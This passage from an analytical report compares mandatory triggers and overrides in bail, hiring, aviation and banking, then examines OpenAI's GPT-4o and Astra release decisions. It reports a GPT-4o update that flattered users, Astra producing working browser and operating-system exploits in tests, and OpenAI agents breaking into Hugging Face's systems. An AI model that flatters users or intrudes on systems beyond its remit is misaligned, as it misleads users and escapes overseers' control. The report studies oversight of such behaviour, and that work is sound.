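In a second comparison, Albright looked only at defendants near the cut-off. The default applies at a score of 13 but not at 14, although the two scores predict almost the same risk. But defendants who score 14 are also labelled "high", and those just above the cut-off are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the jump in lenient decisions at the cut-off before and after the law took effect, and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one.

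| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Sixteen percent of people with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

The lower cut-off helps with another problem. The law required judges to hear the risk level, so some may have learned it only because of the law. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants both had the default after June 2011, so only the label changes between scores of 5 and 6. The jump there before the law was 80 percent of the jump afterwards, which suggests that judges already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. If M is the effect of the label at the upper cut-off, in percentage points, the default's own effect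 is

6.2 − 0.2 × M

M is at most 8.1, because an effect of that size in 80 percent of cases would account for the whole 6.5-point jump before the law. The default's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

In the earlier model of overrides, a rule that people could set aside at almost no cost to themselves was in effect advisory. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky default's larger effect is that it changed who would take the blame. Let m be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases someone without money bail, and d the chance that money bail keeps them in jail. Let B be the blame a judge expects for misconduct after a lenient decision, and J the burden of having jailed someone. The judge demands money when

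m × B > d × J

Suppose m is 20 percent, d is 50 percent, B is 3 and J is 1. The left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge demands money. If the judge can point to the legislature's default when something goes wrong, B might fall to 2. The left side is then 0.4, and the judge releases the person, although the prediction hasn't changed.

The default also affected cases in which the risk level gave judges almost no new information. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent. This increase is consistent with the blame explanation, but also with judges simply obeying a new law.

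Fear of blame could make executives more likely to follow a rule that presumes an AI model should be withheld. A chief executive who withholds Heron can tell investors that the rule called for it, but will not have that excuse if she overrides the rule and turns out to be wrong. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

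### Unequal adherence between judges

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), an earlier draft of the same study, Albright repeated the difference-in-differences comparison separately for white and Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges released similar shares of each group's low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The default raised the share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

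Most of this difference arose because judges responded differently to the law. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants followed the default less, for white and Black defendants alike. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that the default may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places.

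If every decision had followed the default, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. Here, discretion led to less equal treatment of people with the same score.

A statewide adherence rate of 50 percent could mean that half the judges always follow the default and half never do, with no judge picking out the cases where the default is wrong.

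### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail records show every decision, so Albright could measure how judges responded to the default without knowing what defendants did next. Researchers judging whether an override was right face the same problem as in Dane County, because they cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Similarly, hiring researchers cannot observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job.

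Comparing judges by the misconduct rates of the people they release is misleading. If 10 percent of the people released by one judge commit misconduct, compared with 16 percent for another, the first judge may be better at spotting risk, may release fewer people, or may see lower-risk defendants.

One solution is to count outcomes for everyone a rule covers, whether or not they stayed in jail. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked into jail just before and just after a risk score was adopted. After the change, more defendants were released without a cash payment and fewer stayed in jail. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though there were signs that non-violent reoffending rose slightly. Such a comparison can show whether a new system did more harm overall, but not whether judges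 were right to override it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got closer to answering that question by studying courts that assign judges to defendants nearly at random, so different judges should see similar people. In an invented example, three judges each get 100 people with the same risk score.

| Judge | People released | Misconduct among those released |
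|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 5 |
| Moderate | 70 | 9 |
| Lenient | 90 | 14 |

The moderate judge releases 20 more people than the strict judge and sees four more cases of misconduct. The lenient judge releases another 20 and sees five more. If the trend continues, releasing the last ten people would add about three, making 17 in all.

The strict judge's 100 defendants should also include about 17 people who would commit misconduct. Five of them are among the 50 people released, so the other 12 are among the 50 in jail. If the judge had chosen whom to jail at random, there would have been eight or nine of the 17 in each group. The strict judge therefore knows something that the score leaves out.

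The method depends on judges seeing similar defendants. It also requires a guess about the few defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail. The guess is safer when some judges release almost everyone.

The hidden outcomes are different for AI models, because a chief executive who overrides an alarm releases the model, and any harm it does may then come to light. A company can therefore check its overrides more easily than its decisions to withhold models, although some harms could take years to appear or be hard to trace to the model.

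### Most judges' overrides were no better than chance

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of pretrial decisions in an American city from October 2016 onwards. Judges' decisions changed at the cut-off between the algorithm's recommendations, so they were paying some attention to it. A 2022 draft by Angelova and colleagues reports that judges still often overrode the algorithm, jailing people it rated as low-risk and releasing people it rated as high-risk.

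For 90 percent of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to worse results than following it would have. Most of those judges did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10 percent made overrides that improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

A judge who overrides at random is equally likely to follow a correct recommendation and a mistaken one, so most of these judges did not adhere selectively, though the 10 percent who beat the algorithm did. The court lost part of the algorithm's value without gaining anything from the discretion of those who were not selective. The Dane County researchers likewise found no sign of well-chosen overrides.

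Adherence can look selective even when decision makers have no information beyond the score. In Kentucky, judges followed the default for about 75 percent of people with a score of 0 and 28 percent of people with a score of 13, according to Albright's estimates, so they were more likely to follow it when it was more likely to be right. But the score already distinguishes these two groups, so the state could have got much the same result by lowering the cut-off. Showing that discretion adds something requires evidence that judges can tell apart people with the same score.

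A court could try to leave discretion only to the judges who use it well. It would need to see many decisions by each judge to identify them, and some judges would look good or bad by luck. A company's board would find it harder to assess a chief executive who has overridden two alarms, because even being right both times is little evidence of good judgement.

Public scrutiny may raise adherence without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The freelancers in Almog's study followed recommendations less often under scrutiny, and their decisions didn't improve either.

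### Managers who hired against a job test

Companies that test job applicants face the same choice between following a score and trusting a manager's judgement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire someone else.

The companies introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare places that already had it with places that didn't. They measured how well workers and jobs matched by how long workers stayed. In an earlier draft, they estimated that workers stayed about 15 percent longer after the companies introduced the test.

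To judge the overrides, the study compared managers who had similar groups of applicants. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, whereas they should have made better ones if they overruled it because they knew something useful.

For example, suppose two managers have equally good applicants and each hires ten people. One follows the test, and the hires stay for 12 months on average. The other makes three exceptions, and the average is 11 months. That is a total of ten months lost across the ten hires, or a little over three months per exception. The researchers can calculate this without knowing how long any rejected applicant would have stayed.

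The comparison is weaker than random assignment because managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. For example, they might run unpleasant workplaces that people leave sooner. Some apparent exceptions may also not be the manager's choice, because the applicant with the best score turned the job down. Comparing managers with similar applicant groups reduces these problems but can't remove them.

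Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, and that companies could make better hires by limiting their discretion. The finding is about managers who make many exceptions, so it does not rule out that an occasional exception helps. Worse hires on average also do not prove that a manager had no useful information, because the same manager might use good information in one exception and favour a friend's relative in the next two.

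### The case for discretion

Defenders of discretion can point out that each of these studies measures only some of what decision makers want. A manager may hire someone who will treat customers well but leave after eight months over someone who will annoy them but stay a year. If the researchers measure only how long people stay, that choice looks like a mistake.

This objection is weaker for the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. But Kentucky's score combined missed court dates and new arrests in one prediction, and a judge might reasonably worry more about a small chance of serious violence than a large chance of a missed hearing.

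A score also can't include every relevant fact. If a defendant threatened a witness during the arrest, the judge may hear about it in the officer's call, but a checklist built mostly on criminal history would leave it out. Facts like this could explain why 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They may also matter most in unusual cases, where one good override could prevent more harm than several poor ones cause.

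However, people don't reliably notice when a recommendation is wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated. Recommendations that were too high or too low still influenced the sentences, although judges were free to ignore them.

Removing discretion also has drawbacks. In a separate paper, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Time in detention fell by 43 percent, but the share of people who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by an estimated 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Defendants spent a total of 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. If the rise in arrests was due to chance, the programme did more good than harm as long as one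 missed court date was less bad than 26 days of detention.

The reasons people give for overrides can help show whether they had extra information or simply disagreed with the result. "Flight risk" is a poor reason for overriding Kentucky's score, because the score already predicts whether the defendant will come to court. "Threatened a witness during the arrest" adds a fact that someone else can check. Similarly, if Heron's chief executive writes that the model is probably safe, they are only disagreeing with the test. The board could check a claim that 12 of the 64 tasks Heron solved had their answers printed in the instructions.

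## Compliance records: mandatory triggers in aviation and banking

Kentucky's judges could override the bail default with a few words, but airline pilots and American bank regulators work under stricter rules. When a landing or a bank's finances fall short of a set standard, the rules require an action that costs money and embarrasses someone. In both fields, investigators have checked past records to see whether the action was taken.

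### When a crew must abandon a landing

An airliner nearing a runway should be at the right height, speed and angle, with its wheels and flaps out. Pilots call the approach stable when all of this is in place and the aircraft needs only small corrections. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the final report of a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, sort the criteria into three groups:

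- **Flight path:** the aircraft is in line with the runway and on the right slope down to it.
- **Configuration:** the landing gear and flaps are set for landing.
- **Energy:** the speed is close to the planned landing speed, the engine thrust is steady, and the aircraft is sinking at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. About 700 is normal.

Under the Foundation's older guidelines, an approach had to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots were flying on instruments, and by 500 feet in clear weather. A crew that missed the standard had to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Most airlines' policies require a go-around if the aircraft fails any one criterion. The crew can go around until they switch on reverse thrust after touching down.

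Blajev and Curtis estimate from several earlier studies that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95 to 97 percent of those cases. At the upper end of both ranges, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews comply with the rule by abandoning about 12 of them.

Airlines that track their own compliance told the project, off the record, that it had been 3 to 5 percent for years. A couple of airlines reported close to 100 percent. High compliance therefore seems possible, but Blajev and Curtis do not name these airlines or explain how they achieved it.

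The number of approaches counted as unstable depends on the definition. Most policies require a go-around if an approach fails one criterion, but many airlines' monitoring systems report an approach only if it fails more than one, and a US government data programme does so only if it fails more than two. A crew can therefore break the rule without any manager hearing about it.

The verdict may also be unreliable. A pilot writing in Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches* worries that the call "500 feet, stable" has become almost automatic, even when the approach isn't stable. Such a call is a softened verdict like those discussed earlier, but it can come from habit rather than a wish to avoid a quarrel.

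### How many accidents the rule could prevent

Blajev and Curtis estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54 percent of all airline accidents. They multiply 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83 percent, the share that could have been avoided by going around, according to an earlier study. But that study covered only runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, and other landing accidents may be harder to avoid.

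The stable-approach rule alone could prevent far fewer accidents. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation*, by Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, cites industry figures for 2012 to 2016. In those years, 61 percent of accidents happened during approach and landing, and 16 percent of those involved an unstable approach, so unstable approaches were involved in about a tenth of all accidents.

One reason for the gap is that many landings go wrong in the last few seconds. In the Foundation's data, 52 percent of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so a check at 500 feet would not have flagged them, though a late go-around might have prevented some. The check's sensitivity for this kind of accident is therefore only 48 percent.

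### Why crews continue

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world. Many had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing.

| | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
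| Wind shear (a sudden change of wind) | 20 percent | 13 percent |
| Poor view of the runway | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| Contaminated runway, such as one with standing water | 12 percent | 6 percent |
| Felt afterwards that they had made the right decision (1 to 6) | 5.7 | 3.5 |

Random assignment makes the two groups of pilots alike, but the approaches they described still differed. The pilots also knew how each flight had ended, which may have affected how they remembered the risk.

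The middle rows suggest selective adherence, since crews went around more often in bad conditions, but even then they usually landed. If the survey's shares hold across the industry, crews abandoned about 6 percent of unstable approaches to contaminated runways, compared with 3 percent of unstable approaches overall.

Pilots who had continued an unstable approach rated their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision and gave company pressure a low rating. Their experience had probably reassured them, because most described the landing that followed as normal. Only about half of the pilots thought their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach.

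The other pilot could influence the decision to go around. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to feel that the cockpit hierarchy made it hard to call for a go-around.

Many pilots thought the rule was too strict. On average, they believed an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. Pilots who had continued the approach were especially likely to call their company's criteria unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that this belief may be partly an excuse, because the same pilots often regretted landing.

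Managers were poorly placed to correct any of this. Of the 128 the project surveyed, only 45 percent claimed to know their own airline's compliance rate. Those who gave an estimate put it at 34 percent on average, and those who cited their airline's flight data averaged 44 percent. These airlines may have been unusually compliant, but Blajev and Curtis think it more likely that many managers were mistaken.

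Blajev and Curtis call the result "normalization of deviance", a term they take from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People break a rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it becomes normal. The same could happen to a chief executive who overrides several alarms about AI models and sees no harm.

### The risks of going around

Going around has its own risks. Short-haul pilots do it only once or twice a year and long-haul pilots once every two or three years, so neither group gets much practice. The crew must quickly add power, raise the nose, retract the flaps and avoid other traffic. One in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Go-around accidents are less common than approach and landing accidents but kill more people on average.

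Full compliance would make go-arounds far more common. Records of almost 500,000 flights show 29 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches, for all reasons. Crews now continue 388 unstable approaches per 10,000, and if they went around on those too, there would be about 417 go-arounds. If one in ten go-arounds still had a hazardous outcome, the number that did would rise from about three to 42 per 10,000 approaches. Pilots would get more practice, which might lower that share, but air traffic controllers would have many more aircraft to fit back into the queue.

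The crew should therefore go around only when landing is the more dangerous choice. The point where the two risks are equal corresponds to the treatment threshold in medicine, and nobody had worked out where it lies. Blajev and Curtis list finding this "risk balance point" as future work. A compliance rate of 3 percent shows that crews disregard the rule, but without knowing the balance point, we can't tell how many of their decisions were wrong.

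### A trigger lower down

Blajev and Curtis propose to bring the rule closer to what pilots believe and to the real risk. Their version has three heights, or gates:

| Height above the ground | What the crew should have done | If they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Set the gear and flaps for landing | Continue only if they can be fully stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Made the approach fully stable | Continue only if they can be stable by 300 feet |
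| 300 feet and below | Kept the approach stable | Go around without hesitation |

At a normal rate of descent, this gives a crew about 17 more seconds to correct the approach in clear weather, and a full minute more when flying on instruments. Curtis told Premium on Safety (2020) that a crew slightly outside the guidance could continue if they reasonably expected to meet it at the next gate.

The authors chose 300 feet by working out how much height a go-around needs in a bad case. Suppose the engines are idling and the aircraft is sinking at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate. American rules allow engines up to eight seconds to deliver the thrust for a climb. In that time the aircraft would lose

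(1,500 / 60) × 8 = 200 feet

so a crew that acts at 300 feet has at least 100 to spare. The true loss would be smaller, because the descent slows as the engines gain power.

The proposal also leaves some room for judgement. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds if the runway is long and dry, but would keep the limit at seven if it is short and wet. Because they set the limit in advance, they can't invent an exception when they reach it.

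Looser criteria could, however, normalize deviations by permitting them. Crews who learned to ignore the gate at 500 feet may learn to ignore the one at 300, where they have less time to recover. Some crews already delay going around. In the project's review of past incidents, crews hesitated in 39 percent of the high-risk go-arounds and 8 percent of the moderate-risk ones, although the review covered only 43 events, which were not chosen at random.

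The reply is that crews already ignore the upper gates, so replacing the old rule would lose little protection. A rule that requires a go-around only when the danger is clear might be easier to enforce and easier for the second pilot to insist on. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic warnings, which don't depend on a junior pilot having the courage to speak up, and non-punitive follow-up after every unstable landing.

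Compliance figures can't show whether the new rule works better, because it would improve them even if no pilot changed behaviour. Suppose 100 approaches are unstable at 500 feet, 80 of them are stable by 300, and crews go around on three of the other 20. Compliance is 3 percent under the old rule, which counts all 100 approaches, and 15 percent under the new one, which counts only the 20. A fair trial would compare hard landings, runway excursions and dangerous go-arounds before and after the change. The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new guidelines, so the 2017 report contains no evidence on how well they work.

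### A bank's capital and the 90-day deadline

In banking, the measured result is capital, roughly what a bank would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. If borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first. If capital runs out, the bank can't repay everyone, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers insured depositors from a fund that banks pay into.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many regulators let failing banks stay open, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by creating prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. *Bank Regulation* (2011), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the capital categories as they stood then. The table shows two of the main capital ratios, only the first of which weights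 assets by risk.

| Category | Total capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Leverage capital (share of all assets) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | No required action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
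| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Tougher measures, which can include dismissing directors and officers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 percent of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank that fails any one ratio drops to the lower category. Tangible equity is, broadly, the owners' stake minus assets that would be hard to sell, such as goodwill.

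Regulators can miss the 90-day deadline only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC both agree that another course of action would better limit the fund's long-term losses, and document why. The closure rule is therefore presumptive, but its exception is much narrower than Kentucky's "flight risk" because two agencies must approve it and the law allows only one reason.

### Losses despite the rule

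Few banks failed in the years before 2007, so the financial crisis was the rule's first hard test. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 closed or merged with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering any of the three categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

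These losses also show how much recorded capital can overstate a bank's actual capital. A bank that closes with tangible equity of 2 percent should, on paper, be able to repay every depositor. A loss of 27.7 percent means that its assets brought in far less than their recorded value. Part of the difference is the expense of closing the bank and selling its assets, and the rest is losses it had not yet recorded.

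Suppose a bank has lent most of its money to property developers and has a capital ratio of 9 percent. In January several developers stop paying. The bank hopes they will recover, so it does not record the full loss until October, when its capital ratio drops to 1 percent. An examiner who looked at unpaid loans would have seen the trouble in spring, but the capital ratio, which triggers action, looked healthy all summer. By October the developers' half-built houses may be worth much less than they were in January.

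Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Forty percent of the 270 banks were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the process began, so they skipped the first of the three categories. Many banks therefore had little time to carry out a recovery plan. The speed of these failures does not prove that regulators met the 90-day deadline, because that deadline starts only when a bank becomes critically undercapitalised.

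Regulators objected that the crisis was an unfair test of the rule. The Federal Reserve argued that banks had struggled to recover because investors had little capital to offer, whatever the rule required. GAO answered that the rule matters most in a crisis.

The comparison of losses also leaves out one of the rule's possible benefits. FDIC officials said that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the trigger. If so, the rule kept some banks from failing, and those banks would not appear in a comparison of failed banks. Officials also said that the deadline helps regulators resist pressure to keep a failing bank open and gives buyers time to prepare higher bids.

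### Earlier warnings that regulators could ignore

Regulators usually knew about the trouble long before capital fell. GAO checked 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median bank went onto the list 631 days before failure. Examiners' ratings, which cover the quality of a bank's loans and management as well as its capital, also showed problems early. Banks that received an overall rating of 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, typically did so 508 days before they failed.

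The law allowed regulators to act on these signs but did not require them to. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28 percent had received none until the last 90, even counting informal actions such as a bank's written promise to fix a problem. Regulators acted sooner on banks that failed later, for which the figures fell to 22 and 8 percent. The Federal Reserve disputed the description of its enforcement as inconsistent, but GAO found late action by every regulator.

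Congress had once planned a mandatory trigger at this earlier stage. The 1991 law required regulators to set numerical standards for banks' earnings and asset quality. In 1994 Congress dropped the numerical requirement and gave regulators wide discretion over how to use the standards. GAO later found that regulators had made little use of the standards.

In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider bringing back triggers of this kind. Its statistical model combined capital with earnings, bad loans, assets the bank could sell quickly, and reliance on unstable funding. For banks that later failed without ever becoming undercapitalised, the model estimated an average chance of about 20 percent of failing within a year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. The FDIC feared unintended consequences, and a low threshold would force some sound banks to take expensive corrective measures.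 But 26 of 28 experts GAO surveyed thought a trigger based on asset quality would help.

The failures of 2023 exposed the same weakness at much larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category before depositors rushed to withdraw their money that March. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, but its capital ratios did not include those losses. In July 2023 federal regulators proposed that banks with at least $100 billion in assets count losses on bonds they might sell. The proposal still excluded losses on bonds classified as held to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses. Banks fought the wider package of capital rules that included this change, and regulators had not finalised the package two years later.

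### An ignored alarm and a late one

A simple calculation puts the two records side by side. Let s be the sensitivity of the trigger, a the adherence after a correct alarm, and e the share of the harm that the action can still prevent when the alarm sounds. The share of harm prevented is then

s × a × e

| | Sensitivity (s) | Adherence (a) | Harm still preventable (e) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
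| Unstable approaches and runway excursions | 48 percent | 3 percent | At most 100 percent | At most 1.4 percent |
| Capital triggers and bank losses | 92 percent | Assumed to be 100 percent | 3 to 10 percent | 3 to 9 percent |

The banking sensitivity is the share of failed banks that set off the trigger, 270 of 295. The preventable share is GAO's estimated saving of 1 to 3 percent of assets, divided by a typical loss of about 29 percent. That saving could be due to chance, so the true share might be zero. The estimate also leaves out failures that the rule may have deterred.

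The landing rule could prevent up to 48 percent of runway excursions if every crew obeyed it, though the extra go-arounds would cause some accidents. The banking figures in the table are already calculated as if regulators always obey, so stricter enforcement would add nothing, and only an earlier trigger could save much more.

The proposed reforms therefore differ: Blajev and Curtis want a later trigger so that crews will obey it, while GAO wants an earlier one so that regulators act while a bank can still be saved. Each reform could create the problem the other is meant to fix. A crew that waits until 300 feet has less room for error. Bank regulators who must act on early signs will face more false alarms and more protests from banks that still look healthy, and adherence can fall as a trigger becomes stricter.

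Part of the difference in adherence may come from who decides and how much time they have. A pilot has seconds, and going around means admitting to passengers and colleagues that the approach went wrong. A bank regulator has 90 days, does not own the bank, and needs another agency's written agreement to delay. Heron's chief executive has weeks to decide, as a regulator does, but would have to abandon their own plan, as a pilot does.

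The calculation for the 300-foot gate also suggests asking, for any trigger, how much can still go wrong between the alarm and the end of the action. A rule that withdrew Heron only after confirmed attacks would rest on evidence that few people would dispute, but like the capital ratios, it would act too late, after the attacks had happened. A test before release comes early enough to prevent them, but its result is easier to dispute.

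## Case report: OpenAI's release decisions on GPT-4o and Astra

The aviation and banking records cover thousands of decisions. AI companies have made far fewer, and outsiders usually know only what the companies publish about them. OpenAI has described two of its decisions in some detail. In April 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model despite some testers' misgivings. In August 2026, its new model Astra triggered the most serious warning in the company's safety policy, and OpenAI released it 27 days later.

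### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

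According to that account, the update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their responses. But some of the expert testers who tried it before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy, so it had no test results to support the testers' concerns.

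OpenAI had to decide whether an impression nobody had measured was reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked, because people often like flattery. Suppose 20 updates in 100 are sycophantic, and 90 percent of those do well in A/B tests, compared with 70 percent of the others. Then 18 sycophantic updates and 56 others do well, so an update that does well has a 24 percent chance of being sycophantic, up from 20 percent before the test. On these invented figures, the A/B result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards, so it was partly testing the update against the same preferences that had shaped it.

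OpenAI broke no rule by launching the model. The testers' opinions were advisory, and anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to make the case for stopping it. Afterwards the company changed its launch process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release. It promised to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. But it did not specify what would automatically block a launch, so someone must still decide how many testers need to have concerns before a launch is stopped.

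The mistake was fairly easy to undo. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could replace the model for everyone. It could not have recalled a stolen copy of the model or reversed an attack the model had helped carry out. For the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's rules therefore start to apply before release.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

Sycophancy fell outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

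Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after it had applied its protections. Only models scoring "high" or below could be "developed further", and only those scoring "medium" or below could be released. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, suggested that four groups should all have to approve a risky release, and that each should have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. OpenAI left the final decision to its leadership in both the first and second versions.

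That second version, from 15 April 2025, dropped the scores. It has two capability thresholds. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

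OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and at release. Its appendix lists examples of suitable safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not clearly promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

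The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. For example, if OpenAI's filters block 99 percent of harmful requests and the rival's block 60 percent, OpenAI might lower its rate to 90 percent, but not to 60. The clause reduces the disadvantage of being the only careful developer, as in the pausing game described earlier. If both companies followed it, neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's.

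Under another passage, which has no such conditions, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore make the group more lenient without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI's stated reason for releasing Astra, however, was that the safeguards were sufficient, not that a rival had gone first.

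### From the alarm to the release

The alarm came in August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI published the second version.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that it would change the framework, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
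| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) set out the first steps, including isolated testing environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The company also told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

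Early on, OpenAI treated the alarm as a reason to delay Astra rather than cancel it. By 10 August it had said it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported, although it had not yet finished the safeguards.

The company acted on a very strict trigger, since on 7 August it knew only that it could not rule the ability out. Later tests supported the alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes tests in which experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with supervision but no hints. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The test copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke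 through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Part of the delay probably had nothing to do with the framework. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would therefore have slowed some of this work without a verdict on Astra, just as the judge in Dane County would have demanded cash bail in many cases without seeing the recommendation.

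### Whether OpenAI met its condition or redefined it

These events could mean that OpenAI met the framework's condition for resuming development, or that it redefined the rule once the rule began to constrain it.

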